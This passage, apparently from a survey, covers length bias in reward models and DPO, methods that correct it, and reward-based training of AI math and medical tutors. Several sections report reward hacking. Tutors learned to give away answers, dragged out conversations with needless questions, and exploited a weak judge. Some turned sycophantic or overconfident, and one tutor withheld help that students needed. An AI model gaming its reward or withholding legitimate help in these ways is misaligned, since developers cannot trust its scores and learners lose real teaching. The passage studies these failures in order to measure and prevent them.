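On WebGPT, balancing removed the preference for length, but the reward model was then little more accurate than guessing. The results were more encouraging on Stack, where the policy tuned with the balanced reward model averaged 148 tokens and won 57% of comparisons against the policy tuned with the ordinary one, which averaged 257. On RLCD, the correlation between length and reward hardly changed, so the number of pairs in which the longer response was preferred was not the only source of the bias.

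Random pairing maintained accuracy and lowered the correlation on all three datasets, but it did not reliably shorten the tuned policy's responses. It would also do little for a tutor, because a reply about the wrong topic is easy to reject, whereas explanation B is about fractions and entirely correct.

These experiments date from 2023. Developers of newer reward models select training data to remove the preference for length. *One Bias After Another* found that this can overcorrect.

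A developer can avoid both length bias and overcorrection by writing pairs that differ in one respect, as Petukhova and Kochmar did for tutoring, and ensuring that the longer reply wins about half of them. In one pair, the 56-word version of explanation A would beat the 47-word version because it contains the missing step. In another, the 56-word version would beat a longer copy that adds general remarks about fractions. Length then doesn't predict the winner, but the reward model can still learn that the missing step is valuable. This method takes teachers' time, since they have to check that each rewrite changed only what it was meant to change.

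### Correcting the reward model

ODIN (2024) gives the reward model two outputs, one for length and one for quality, so the developer can train the policy on the quality score alone. It measures the link between length and reward with a linear correlation, which doesn't capture nonlinear relationships.

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, fitted a curve instead. They first trained a reward model in the usual way, bias included. They then trained a small network to predict its scores from the number of tokens alone. Finally, they continued training the reward model with the loss

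$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_R+\big|\operatorname{corr}(r,\hat r)\big|$$

where $\mathcal{L}_R$ is the usual loss for fitting raters' choices, $r$ is the reward model's score and $\hat r$ is the score that the small network predicts from length. The second term pushes the reward model towards scores that length cannot predict. The two networks took turns, switching every eight training steps, so that the small one could keep up with changes in the bias.

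The fitted curve rose steeply for short responses, flattened for longer ones and in some cases dipped at the end. A fixed penalty per word would therefore penalise long responses too much. If a reward model's scores stop rising with length at 150 words, the penalty would still lower the score for a worked example that comes after that point.

After the correction, the reward model's accuracy fell on the 58% of test pairs in which raters had preferred the longer response. It rose on the rest, and overall accuracy fell slightly. Ranking by length alone would score 100% on the first group, so Zhao and colleagues argue that accuracy fell there because the model had stopped using length as a shortcut. That is plausible, but accuracy would also fall on those pairs if the model had stopped rewarding useful detail. The method also requires a second network and a longer training run.

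#### Calibration after training

*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* avoids retraining. For each response, it estimates the typical score for responses of similar length and subtracts that estimate from the response's score. The developer needs only a set of scored responses.

Subtracting the overall length trend from scores can create a new bias because prompts differ in how long a good answer should be. Suppose one prompt asks for a hint and another for a full solution. Two hints, of 40 and 60 words, both score 1, and two solutions, of 240 and 260 words, both score 3. The score doesn't depend on length within either pair, but across all four replies it rises by about 0.01 per word. Subtracting 0.01 per word gives the hints 0.6 and 0.4 and the solutions 0.6 and 0.4. Length and score now have almost no overall relation, but the shorter reply in each pair scores higher. Because training compares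 replies to the same prompt, it would favor the shorter ones.

*Reward Bias Substitution* found something similar when it retested the calibration on five reward models. On AlpacaEval, the average strength of the correlation across all prompts fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Within prompts, the four newer reward models all ended up favouring shorter responses, and in three of them this new bias was stronger than the original length bias. On school mathematics questions, all five ended up favouring longer responses. When the researchers used the calibrated scores to choose the best of many sampled answers, the length-controlled win rate fell in two cases and rose in two others.

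The correction by Zhao and colleagues also measures correlation across a batch of responses to different prompts, so it may carry the same risk.

#### Removing a direction inside the model

*One Bias After Another* changes what goes into the score. Just before a reward model gives its score, it represents the response as a long list of numbers, $h$. The researchers collected these lists for verbose and concise correct answers to the same questions, averaged each group, and took the difference between the averages as the direction of verbosity, $p$. They scaled $p$ to a length of 1 and removed that direction from every new response:

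$$h_{\text{new}}=h-(p\cdot h)\,p$$

In a test with 64 candidate answers per prompt, the average strength of the correlation within prompts fell from 0.10 to 0.04. The length-controlled win rate improved with four of the five reward models, but average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. The operation can also reduce overcorrection, because it removes sensitivity to verbosity in either direction. In the Skywork model that had penalised long answers, the correlation between length and score rose slightly, from 0.267 to 0.305.

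This method takes the least work to apply to an existing reward model, as it needs a few hundred contrasting examples and no retraining. However, its own developers ran the comparison in which it beat calibration. They also needed new examples to build the direction for general prompts, because the one built from mathematics questions was too narrow. Developers of an AI tutor should contrast good explanations with padded copies, because if the longer examples contained extra worked steps, removing the direction could stop the reward model from detecting those steps.

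### Changing the DPO loss

DPO has no separate reward model to correct, so the remedy has to go into the loss. Ordinary DPO's loss for a pair is $-\log\sigma(u)$, where $u$ is the implied reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. Park and colleagues derived their version, R-DPO, by subtracting $\alpha|y|$ from the reward, where $\alpha$ is the charge per token. The loss becomes

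$$-\log\sigma\big(u+\alpha(|y_w|-|y_l|)\big)$$

In effect, the loss attributes part of the rater's choice to length, which leaves less for the policy to fit. For example, suppose $\alpha=0.01$ and the two responses in a pair differ by 200 tokens. At the start of training, ordinary DPO gives the pair a weight of 0.5, while R-DPO gives it 0.12 if the rater chose the longer response and 0.88 if the rater chose the shorter one.

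On dialogue and summarisation, R-DPO produced much shorter responses than DPO with the same $\beta$, and GPT-4 judged the two about equally good. A developer could also shorten DPO's responses by raising $\beta$, which keeps the policy closer to its starting point. R-DPO reached the same length with a lower $\beta$ and won up to 20% more often, so it shortens responses while leaving the policy freer to change in other ways.

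#### Averaging or sampling the tokens

SimPO and SamPO, also from 2024, address the way DPO adds up a term for every token. SimPO replaces the sum with an average and drops the starting model from the calculation:

$$r(x,y)=\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

It also requires the preferred response to score higher than the rejected one by a set margin. Dropping the starting model from the loss saves memory but removes the term that discourages the policy from drifting away from that model.

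In tests by Lu and colleagues, SimPO's replies on HH-RLHF averaged under 15 tokens and often left out necessary content. For example, SimPO replied "Sure!" where the preferred response was "I'll give you the links." GPT-4 still preferred SimPO's replies to the starting model's 79% of the time, so the win rate alone would have hidden the problem. SimPO also lowered a 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy on school mathematics from 40.6% to 29.6%. Lu and colleagues kept most settings the same for every method, which may have disadvantaged SimPO. With Llama 3 8B, SimPO had a length-controlled win rate of 31.3%, compared with 23.2% for ordinary DPO.

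Their own method, SamPO, randomly samples as many tokens from each response as the shorter one contains and adds up only those tokens' log-ratios. This takes little extra computation. In the earlier example of a 50-token and a 250-token explanation with equal log-ratios per token, both would get an implied reward of 0.1. On HH-RLHF, SamPO's responses averaged 113 tokens, compared with 250 for DPO, and its win rate over the starting model was 83%, compared with DPO's 74%.

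#### Estimating the raters' bias

SamPO corrects the arithmetic of the loss but leaves the raters' preference for length in the data. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, model that preference directly. Their loss for a pair judged by rater $k$ is

$$-\log\sigma\big(u+\theta_k d\big)$$

where $\theta_k$ is how strongly that rater favours long responses. The value of $d$ is 1 if only the preferred response is long, −1 if only the rejected one is, and 0 otherwise. A response counts as long if it has at least 1.5 times as many words as its rival. Training estimates $\theta_k$ together with the policy, so the developer does not have to choose a charge per token. Without rater identities, one shared $\theta$ works about as well.

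Ferrara and colleagues compared the methods on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 people judged about 10,500 pairs of responses. The gap in the table is the accuracy of the policy's implied reward on held-out pairs where one response is long, minus its accuracy on other pairs. A large positive gap suggests the policy has learned the raters' preference for length, and a negative gap suggests it now favours short responses.

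| | 0.5B model: tokens | 0.5B model: gap | 8B model: tokens | 8B model: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Starting model** | 289 | – | 310 | – |
| **DPO** | 385 | 0.126 | 378 | 0.095 |
| **R-DPO, α = 0.005** | 311 | −0.040 | 317 | −0.038 |
| **SamPO** | 421 | 0.088 | 383 | 0.061 |
| **BA-DPO, shared θ** | 341 | 0.019 | 344 | 0.034 |

R-DPO undid most of the lengthening but appears to have overcorrected. Training with SamPO produced even longer answers than DPO, which is consistent with SamPO not correcting for the raters' own preference for longer answers. BA-DPO removed about half of the lengthening and brought the gap close to zero. It is unclear whether half is the right amount, because the reward model used to judge quality gave higher scores to longer answers.

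Ferrara and colleagues prove that preference data alone cannot distinguish a bias that all raters share from a real advantage of longer answers. If every rater's bias $\theta_k$ were higher by some amount, and the true reward for long responses were lower by the same amount, the model would predict the same votes. During training, every $\theta_k$ started at zero and settled at about 0.7 to 0.8. Long responses had a 73% win rate (log-odds of 0.99), so the method treated most of that preference as bias and the rest as quality.

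Ferrara and colleagues suggest using a small set of judgments from unbiased raters to fix the overall level. For a tutor, these could come from teachers who have marked which sentences the student needs.

A useful side effect of the 1.5 threshold is that a teacher's preference for the 56-word version of A keeps its full weight, because that version is only 1.2 times as long as the original. But the 80-word version with a worked example exceeds the threshold, so BA-DPO would discount a preference for it even if the student was a novice.

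### Penalising length during reinforcement learning

With an explicit reward, the developer can subtract something for length while the policy trains. Singhal and colleagues used

$$R'=R+\Big(1-\frac{|y|}{N}\Big)s$$

where $N$ is the longest response they wanted and $s$ is the recent standard deviation of the rewards. A response half as long as $N$ gains half a standard deviation, and a response longer than $N$ loses some of its reward.

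Training with this penalty failed on WebGPT and Stack because the reward never rose. On RLCD, the average response fell from 94 tokens to 72, but the policy won only 44% of comparisons with the one trained without a penalty. Another method replaced overlong responses with others from the same batch, so that no update could reinforce the overlong ones. This cut WebGPT responses from 230 tokens to 127 with little loss in win rate (48%), but failed on the other two datasets.

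Those failures fit their finding that most of the learned reward came from length. Once the penalty cancelled that part, the policy had little else to learn from. Current reward models contain more information about quality, so training with a length penalty doesn't have to fail, but it can now appear to succeed when it hasn't.

### When a length penalty creates a different fault

*Reward Bias Substitution* (May 2026) tested a simple per-token penalty in GRPO. The policy was Llama 3.2 3B, and a Skywork reward model with eight billion parameters supplied the score:

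$$\tilde r(x,y)=r_\phi(x,y)-\lambda\,\frac{|y|}{100}$$

Setting $\lambda=8$ reduces the reward by 8 points for every 100 tokens. The researchers trained four copies of the policy at each of three values of $\lambda$ (0, 4 and 8), then tested what else had changed.

| | No penalty | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| **Average length in tokens** | 204 | 170 |
| **Average confidence the model expressed** | 0.80 | 0.84 |
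| **How well confidence separated right from wrong answers (AUC)** | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| **Accuracy on open-ended factual questions (TriviaQA)** | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have concluded that the penalty had removed some padding without harming the model. The policies trained without a penalty kept the confidence and accuracy of the original model, so the penalty, not reinforcement learning alone, caused the damage.

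The paper calls this bias substitution. Training pushes a policy toward any available way of raising its reward, so penalising one way strengthens the incentive to use the others. Length and confidence are connected because caveats take up words. Reward models also score answers lower for containing caveats. *One Bias After Another* found that adding "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers lowered reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. Dropping caveats therefore reduces a policy's length penalty and may also raise its score from the reward model.

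This explains the rise in confidence better than the fall in accuracy. Accuracy may have fallen because shorter answers left the model less room to work towards a fact before stating it. The experiment also used only one small policy and one reward model, so the size of the effect could be quite different in a larger tutor.

Ferrara and colleagues saw a similar shift in formatting. When they raised R-DPO's length penalty to 0.02 per token, a value from published work, responses shrank to 138 tokens. The share containing Markdown, such as headings and bullet points, rose to 70%, compared with 62% under DPO and 58% in the starting model.

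#### What earlier studies left out

*Reward Bias Substitution* also surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference tuning. To show that a correction succeeded, a study would have to report whether the tuned model's responses got better and whether any other unwanted feature changed.

None of the 30 corrections did. For five, quality fell in at least one setting, though in two of those cases the drop appeared only when the paper retested the method. For another 12, the papers showed that the tuned model had improved but did not report enough about other features. For the remaining 13, the papers did not measure the tuned model's quality. Many of these corrections may have worked, but we can't tell which from the published results.

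### Why a fixed test set cannot reveal the problem

A typical test checks whether the corrected reward model still picks the better responses from a fixed set without relying on length. But during training the policy writes new responses, which depend partly on the tendencies it started with.

Suppose a reward model gives equal credit for length, confidence and teaching quality, and a correction removes the credit for length. The policy then stops seeking length, and anything that tends to accompany length in its responses changes too. In the simplified setting that *Reward Bias Substitution* uses for its proof, the changes are

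$$\Delta_{\text{confidence}}=-\frac{c_1}{\beta}\qquad\qquad \Delta_{\text{quality}}=-\frac{c_2}{\beta}$$

where $c_1$ is the correlation between length and confidence in the starting model's responses, and $c_2$ is the correlation between length and quality. The table adapts the four cases in the proof, with $\beta=1$ and all features measured in standard deviations.

| In the starting model, longer responses are | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
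|---|---|---|---|
| Worse, and equally confident | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| Worse, and less confident | +0.5 | +0.5 | Improvement with a side effect |
| Slightly better, and less confident | +0.5 | −0.1 | Bias substitution |
| Better, and equally confident | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The reward model, the correction and the test set are identical in all four rows, so any score calculated from them must be too, even if the test set includes the true quality of every response. Adding more test questions or kinds of test pair does not help, because the missing information is how the starting model writes.

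Accuracy also doesn't measure the scale of a reward model's scores. Halving all the scores leaves the rankings, and so the accuracy, unchanged, but the penalty for moving away from the starting model then counts for twice as much relative to the scores, as if the developer had doubled $\beta$. A correction that shrinks the scores can therefore change the tuned policy without affecting the test result.

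Fixed tests still have some value. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which the accuracy of ten reward models had a rank correlation of 0.61 with the performance of the policies trained on them. A developer can use a fixed test to reject a bad correction early, then study the tuned policy before accepting a correction that passes.

#### What the paper recommends

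The main recommendation is to use the corrected reward in a short training run, or to select the best of many sampled responses, and compare the results with those from the uncorrected reward. The developer should report changes in quality, length, confidence and sycophancy (agreeing with the user when the user is wrong). The judge of quality should be independent of the reward model, or it may have the same faults.

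The paper also recommends repeating the test with at least two starting models from different families, reporting the spread of the reward scores before and after the correction, and measuring the link with length within each prompt. Even then, the developer can claim only that no substitution occurred among the features measured.

### What a shortened tutor might drop

A per-token penalty is the same for every token, whether or not it helps to teach. Explanation A ends by asking "what do you get when you add 6/8 and 1/8?" Replacing the question with "the sum is 7/8" would save six words, so a penalty on length alone favours giving away the answer.

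The length penalty could also remove the step the student is missing. The nine-word sentence that explains where the 6 comes from is about 12 tokens long, so at $\lambda=8$ it would lower the reward by nearly one point. The policy will keep the sentence only if it raises the reward model's score by more than that, and a general reward model may not detect what this student is missing. A follow-up such as "Why does the 8 stay the same?" could be lost in the same way, because a reply of just "Correct!" is shorter.

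An overconfident tutor would assume it knows why a student made a mistake. The answer 4/12 could be a slip or a misunderstanding, and asking which one takes more words than assuming. Agreeing can also take fewer words than disagreeing. *Reward Bias Substitution* analysed 14,375 responses from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than those that did not. The data are not about teaching, but telling a student that 4/12 is right also takes fewer words than explaining why it is wrong.

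The developer can give the uncorrected and corrected tutors the same student questions and track these quantities together:

| Quantity | What to measure | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| **Length** | Average words in hints, corrections and full solutions, separately | All three shrink towards the same length |
| **Worked steps** | Share of replies that contain every step the student needs | The share falls |
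| **Work left to the student** | Share that end with a question, and share that give the final answer | Fewer questions, more answers |
| **Checks of understanding** | How often the tutor asks for a reason after a correct answer | The tutor moves on at once |
| **Confidence** | How sure the tutor sounds about the cause of a mistake, and how often it is right | It sounds surer but is right no more often |
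| **Agreement** | Share of wrong answers that the tutor accepts | The share rises |
| **Accuracy** | Errors that teachers find in the tutor's own explanations | Errors rise while multiple-choice scores hold steady |
| **Teaching quality** | Teachers' choices between the two tutors' replies | The shorter replies lose |

If teaching quality falls, *Reward Bias Substitution* suggests trying the correction at several lower strengths. With a GRPO penalty, the developer could try $\lambda$ at 1, 2 and 4 as well as 8. If one of the weaker settings beats no correction, the original penalty was too strong. If none does, the penalty is probably removing words that help readers learn, and the developer needs a correction that removes padding but keeps those words.

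## Tuning an assistant to teach

Removing length bias does not make an assistant teach. The 50-word version of explanation B still solves the whole problem for the student who wrote 4/12. A developer who wants replies more like explanation A has to ask for them or reward them. Only 15 of the 88 tutoring studies that Adak and colleagues examined trained a model specifically for tutoring.

### Instructions alone

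The cheapest method is to put the teaching rules in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the student's first message. For the fraction problem, the prompt might read: "Name the mistake, explain why it fails, and leave the last step to the student." *LearnLM* predicts that prompting will remain the best option for most education products, because tuning a separate model for each one costs too much and better base models keep coming out.

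Prompts do not reliably stop a model from giving answers away. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, tested several models as tutors on 500 mathematics problems, with another language model playing the student. GPT-4o gave away the solution in 35% of conversations, DeepSeek V3 in 47% and Qwen2.5-72B in 61%.

Newer general-purpose models also vary when given the same instruction to teach by asking guiding questions. In *PEARL* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 3 Flash scored 80.4 out of 100 for not revealing answers, and GPT-5.1 scored 51.6. Yet teachers who compared whole conversations without knowing which tutor was which preferred both models to the tutor trained for the study. A developer should therefore try a good prompt on a strong current model before training a smaller one.

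### Training a model to follow teaching instructions

For *LearnLM*, Google trained Gemini to better follow prompts that specify a teaching style. The right behaviour for a tutor differs between ages, subjects and cultures, so Google left the choice of style to the teacher or developer.

The instructions at the start of LearnLM's training conversations have to be specific. Vague ones were counterproductive, because a model learns to ignore an instruction that doesn't help it predict the reply. For example, "Leave the last step to the student" helps the model predict how explanation A ends, but "be helpful" fits A and B equally well.

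Google used imitation, then a reward model, then reinforcement learning. At every stage, it mixed the teaching data with Gemini's ordinary data so that the model would keep its other abilities. By December 2024, some of the teaching data had gone into Gemini 2.0.

Teaching experts then compared LearnLM with other models in 49 scenarios. They preferred LearnLM by 31% over GPT-4o, 11% over Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 13% over Gemini 1.5 Pro. These figures are average preference strengths from a seven-point scale, not win rates. The comparison with Gemini 1.5 Pro is the most informative because Google built LearnLM from that model, so the difference reflects the added teaching data.

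But the educators who had played the students showed no substantial preference between LearnLM and Gemini 1.5 Pro. LearnLM also averaged 174 words per turn, about a third more than Gemini 1.5 Pro's 130. *LearnLM* found no clear overall relation between length and perceived quality, and Claude lost to LearnLM despite averaging 179 words. These results do not show how LearnLM would have compared with Gemini 1.5 Pro at equal length.

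The role-players' comments show the benefit and the risk of teaching a model to withhold answers. Those who preferred LearnLM mentioned giving away answers in 34% of the explanations for their preference, compared with 19% among those who preferred another model. But one educator found LearnLM "too reticent to help by giving answers" when the student clearly needed them.

### Rewarding a correct next answer

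Experts' preferences reward what looks like good teaching. Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, also rewarded replies for their predicted effect on the student. For each tutor turn in a set of mathematics conversations, they collected four candidate replies, one from the human tutor and three from language models. They scored each candidate with

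$$s=\lambda y+(1-\lambda)r$$

where $y$ is the predicted probability that the student's next answer will be correct, and $r$ is GPT-4o's rating of the reply on a teaching rubric, scaled to between 0 and 1. The prediction comes from a model that estimates what the student knows from the conversation so far. Setting $\lambda$ to 0.5 gives the two parts equal weight. When two candidates' scores differed by more than 0.1, the pair went into the preference data.

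The researchers first trained Llama 3.1 8B to imitate GPT-4o's replies, then tuned it with DPO on 9,662 preference pairs. The average predicted chance of a correct next answer rose from 0.47 after imitation to 0.65 after DPO. GPT-4o with a detailed prompt reached only 0.49. On the rubric, the tuned model scored 9.37 out of 10, almost the same as GPT-4o's 9.40.

The tuned model did this mainly by asking for smaller steps. In one problem, Chloe buys strawberries at $50 a dozen and sells them at $30 per half dozen, and the student forgets to subtract their cost. GPT-4o worked out the profit on half a dozen and asked the student to recalculate the total. The tuned model asked the student to divide $50 by 2. The predicted chance of a correct answer was 59% after GPT-4o's reply and 84% after the tuned model's.

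A smaller step helps a student who is stuck, but this reward also favours questions that are too easy. The student who wrote 4/12 could answer "What is 6 + 1?" without learning anything about denominators. The rubric discourages such questions somewhat, and Scarlatos and colleagues say that most of their model's questions required more than simple arithmetic.

The evidence that students would do better with the tuned model is weak. GPT-3.5 played the student in the test conversations, and no real students used the tutor. Two university students ranked the replies by how likely each was to lead to a correct answer. Their average rankings favoured the tuned model, but they hardly agreed with each other (rank correlation 0.06).

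### Good replies with one fault added

*Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (Petukhova, Nguyen and Kochmar, 2026) built preference pairs without predicting what the student would do. GPT-5 wrote a good reply to a student's wrong solution, and GPT-4.1 then made it worse in one respect. The worse version might contain a factual error, miss the mistake, fail to address the misunderstanding, reveal the final answer or be unclear. The "unclear" versions were often harmless paraphrases, so those pairs counted half as much in training.

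The developers trained Qwen3-8B to imitate tutoring conversations, then applied DPO to 29,390 of these pairs. They also gave the model the correct solution and told it whether the student was right. GPT-5 checked the replies for factual errors:

| Model | Replies without factual errors |
|---|---|
| **Qwen3-8B before tuning** | 13.7% |
| **After imitation** | 59.7% |
| **After DPO** | 60.1% |
| **After DPO with 20,000 extra pairs containing wrong numbers** | 70.1% |
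| **GPT-5** | 96.2% |

The extra pairs helped because the model often copied the wrong number from the problem or the student's work. Even so, when the student had made a mistake, only 57% of the final model's replies were free of errors, which is too unreliable for a tutor even if it asks good questions.

In a human evaluation, annotators preferred the final model to GPT-5 in 54.3% of comparisons. The most common reason was that GPT-5 had revealed the answer. They preferred the final model to the version trained only by imitation in 35.3% of comparisons, but they could also rate a pair equal, so the imitation version may not have won all the rest. With only about 35 comparisons in each pairing, the evaluation is too small to show that the final model teaches better than GPT-5 or that DPO improved on imitation.

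### Rewarding a simulated student's later success

The last two methods train on single replies, but a good hint may not help the student until several turns later. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues therefore trained a tutor, Qwen2.5-7B, on whole conversations with Llama 3.1 8B playing the student. For each problem, the two models held eight conversations of up to 16 turns. Each conversation received one reward at the end, and GRPO used the differences between the rewards to update the tutor.

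The reward is

$$r=r_{\text{sol}}+(r_{\text{ped}}-1)\lambda$$

The score $r_{\text{sol}}$ is the share of correct answers the simulated student gives when it answers the problem several times after the conversation. An LLM judge checks whether the tutor gave away the solution and whether it gave suitable help. If every check passes, $r_{\text{ped}}$ is 1 and the conversation keeps its full score. Otherwise, $r_{\text{ped}}$ is 0 and the reward falls by $\lambda$.

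The table shows results on held-out problems, with a judge from a different model family. The middle column gives the rise in the simulated student's success rate, in percentage points.

| Tutor | Rise in success rate | Conversations that gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| **Before tuning** | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| **λ = 0** | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| **λ = 0.5** | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| **λ = 0.75** | 25.3 | 10.6% |
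| **λ = 1.0** | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| **λ = 1.25** | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| **λ = 1.5** | 21.2 | 5.4% |
| **LearnLM 2.0 Flash** | 4.3 | 0.9% |

With no penalty, the tutor learned to give the answer, because a student who can read the answer in the conversation can repeat it. A penalty of 0.5 removed most of this behaviour and lowered the success rate by only 5 points. The results don't change steadily as $\lambda$ rises, so a developer should try several values.

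LearnLM almost never gave away the solution, but the simulated student's success rate hardly rose. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues suggest that LearnLM may withhold too much help when a student needs direct guidance. The simulated student may also have been unable to use hints that a real student would have understood.

#### How the penalty changes the best reply

Suppose the tutor can reply to the student who wrote 4/12 with explanation A, explanation B or just the question "What do you notice about the denominators?" The invented figures below give the simulated student's success rate after each reply and how often the judge rejects that reply. The judge sometimes rejects A because it converts 3/4 to 6/8 and leaves the student only a simple addition.

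The average reward is the success rate minus $\lambda$ times the rejection rate:

| Reply | Success rate | Rejected | λ = 0 | λ = 0.75 | λ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Explanation B** | 0.95 | 90% | **0.95** | 0.28 | −0.40 |
| **Explanation A** | 0.80 | 20% | 0.80 | **0.65** | 0.50 |
| **Bare question** | 0.55 | 0% | 0.55 | 0.55 | **0.55** |

B scores highest when $\lambda$ is below about 0.21, A between 0.21 and 1.25, and the bare question above 1.25. All three values in the table are within the range that Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues tested. The best $\lambda$ depends on how strict the judge is, so a developer cannot simply copy it from another project.

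The same reward can favor explaining to a stuck student if the simulated student is realistic. Suppose the student does not know how many eighths make a quarter, so the success rate falls to 0.60 after A and 0.10 after the bare question. At $\lambda=1.5$, A now scores 0.30 and the question scores 0.10, so the tutor learns to explain. But if the simulated student still works out the answer from the bare question 55% of the time, the question scores 0.55 and the tutor learns to withhold help from a student who needs it.

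### Combining several teaching aims

A single accept-or-reject judgment gives the tutor little information about what to improve. PEARL scores eight aspects of a conversation: accuracy, not revealing the answer, completeness, cognitive load, guiding questions, encouraging students to think about their own thinking, adapting to the student, and emotional support. A conversation that ends before the tutoring is complete gets no credit on any of them.

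Averaging the eight scores would give more influence to those that vary most. Suppose the scores for not revealing answers have a standard deviation of 0.3 across the sampled conversations, while those for emotional support have one of 0.05. A conversation one standard deviation above average would gain six times as much from the first as from the second. Chang and colleagues therefore standardise each aspect separately before averaging:

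$$A(\tau^i)=\frac{1}{8}\sum_{k=1}^{8}\frac{\tilde r_k(\tau^i)-\text{mean}_k}{\text{std}_k}$$

Here $\tau^i$ is one of the sampled conversations, $\tilde r_k$ is its score on aspect $k$, and the mean and standard deviation cover all conversations sampled for the same problem. Standardising can also magnify trivial differences, so they first round each score to 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9.

The training raised the average score of Qwen3-30B-A3B from 69.1 to 84.2, as judged by Gemini 3.1 Pro. The tuned model's score for not revealing answers rose from 41.1 to 76.5. Teachers preferred the tuned tutor in 64% of comparisons with the original and preferred the original in 31%. They preferred GPT-5.1 to the tuned tutor by 52% to 38%, and Gemini 3 Flash by 56% to 38%.

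#### Endless questioning

Reinforcement learning at first lengthened the conversations from 6.8 rounds to 16.7, while the average score from PEARL's own reward model rose from 81.5 to 88.6. Each additional question gives the tutor another chance to show guidance and adaptation, so a tutor can score well by continuing to ask questions instead of finishing the lesson.

Chang and colleagues added a penalty for extra turns:

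$$\tilde r_k=\ell_k+(r'_k-\ell_k)\,\gamma^{\,N-N_{\min}}$$

where $r'_k$ is the rounded score, $\ell_k$ is the bottom of its rounding band, $N$ is the number of turns, and $N_{\min}$ is the number in the shortest completed conversation for the same problem. The factor $\gamma$ is at most 1. A score of 0.7 has a band that starts at 0.6, so even a very long conversation keeps at least 0.6 and still beats one that scored 0.5. Unlike a fixed charge per word, the penalty can't make a tutor prefer a clearly worse conversation because it is shorter.

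With the penalty, the average number of rounds fell from 15.0 to 6.9, and the reward model's score rose slightly, from 92.1 to 92.9. The scores for guiding questions and adaptation fell by 4.7 and 3.2 points, so some of the extra turns may have been useful. The penalty counts turns, not words, so the tutor can still make each turn longer.

### Simulated students who learn too easily

A simulated student can take part in thousands of conversations overnight, but the tutor learns to teach that student and not a real one. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated replies with what middle-school students had written in about 2,000 real tutoring conversations. One simulator was GPT-4.1 with a prompt adapted from the one Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues used.

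That simulator made the same kind of move as the real student, such as offering an answer, only 50% of the time. When the real student made an error, the simulator made the same one 2% of the time. Training on real conversations raised the match rate for moves to as much as 68%, but the rate for errors never passed about 8%. Matching errors exactly is a demanding test, since another real student might also have made a different one. Still, a tutor trained with such simulators would get little practice with a student who keeps adding denominators after the first hint.

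*StudentSim* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a separate simulator for each of 60 learners of chess, English writing or mathematics. It first trained a model on many learners' records, then adapted it to each learner's own. In chess, the simulators predicted a player's move 51% of the time, compared with 23% for GPT-5.4 imitating the same player. Experts rated a chess tutor trained with one of these simulators as more accurate and better at guiding learners than one trained with GPT-5.4 as the student.

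These simulators may still learn too easily. In the training records, the tutor's guidance is followed by the correct answer instead of what the real learner did next. The measure of responsiveness counts how often the simulator reaches the correct answer, so a simulator that always accepted good advice would get a perfect score, even though many real students would need a second explanation.

A developer can at least test the tutor with simulators it was not trained with. PEARL outscored its starting model by 11.0 to 14.9 points with three different simulators. This suggests that the tutor had not just adapted to one simulator, but all three could share a fault.

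### Exploiting the judge

In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), models trained to write human-like conversation exploited their judge, a small language model. They wrote very long replies, repeated what the other person had said and asked needless clarifying questions. Adding a reward based on length led to new exploits. The same tricks worked less well on a stronger judge, Claude Opus 4.5, which was too expensive to use in training.

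Needless questions are especially hard to detect in a tutor, because good tutors ask questions too. Petukhova and colleagues used two automatic graders to assess SocraticLM, an existing tutor that often asks general questions unrelated to the student's mistake. The smaller grader rated 92% of SocraticLM's factually correct replies as giving the student a clear next step, but only 5% as clearly identifying the mistake. Rewarding only clear next steps would therefore encourage a tutor to ask questions without identifying the mistake.

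Rewards for good outcomes and friendliness can also have side effects. *ClinTutor-R1* (2025), which trains a tutor for medical students, found that rewarding a correct final diagnosis taught the tutor to reveal the diagnosis early. When the reward emphasised friendliness, the tutor sometimes avoided correcting dangerous reasoning. To fix this, the paper scores several aspects of teaching separately and lets a safety check override those scores.

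### Giving students the style they prefer

An assistant can also adapt to each student without further training. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) introduces TutorDuel, a dataset of answers in six teaching styles, including worked examples, guiding questions and a concise cheat sheet. A program shows a student two answers to each question and uses the student's choices and those of earlier students to pick the styles it shows next.

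Language models playing students with written profiles made the choices. For students and topics not used to design it, the program closed 44% to 48% of the gap between choosing styles at random and always showing the student's two favourites.

That result measures students' preferences, not their learning. The student who wrote 4/12 might keep choosing full solutions like explanation B, and the program would then show more of them. Puech and colleagues warn that the style a student prefers may not be the one that best supports learning. They recommend combining students' choices with measures of learning, and letting students see and change the teaching style.

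### Comparing the methods

| Method | What it rewards | Source of the signal | Main problem | Length before and after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ***LearnLM*** | Following teaching instructions | Human raters | Sometimes withholds needed help | 130 → 174 words per turn |
| **Scarlatos and colleagues** | A correct next answer and a good rubric score | A student model and GPT-4o | Can favour questions that are too easy | Not in the main results |
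| **Petukhova and colleagues** | Replies without a deliberately added fault | GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 | Frequent factual errors | Not in the main results |
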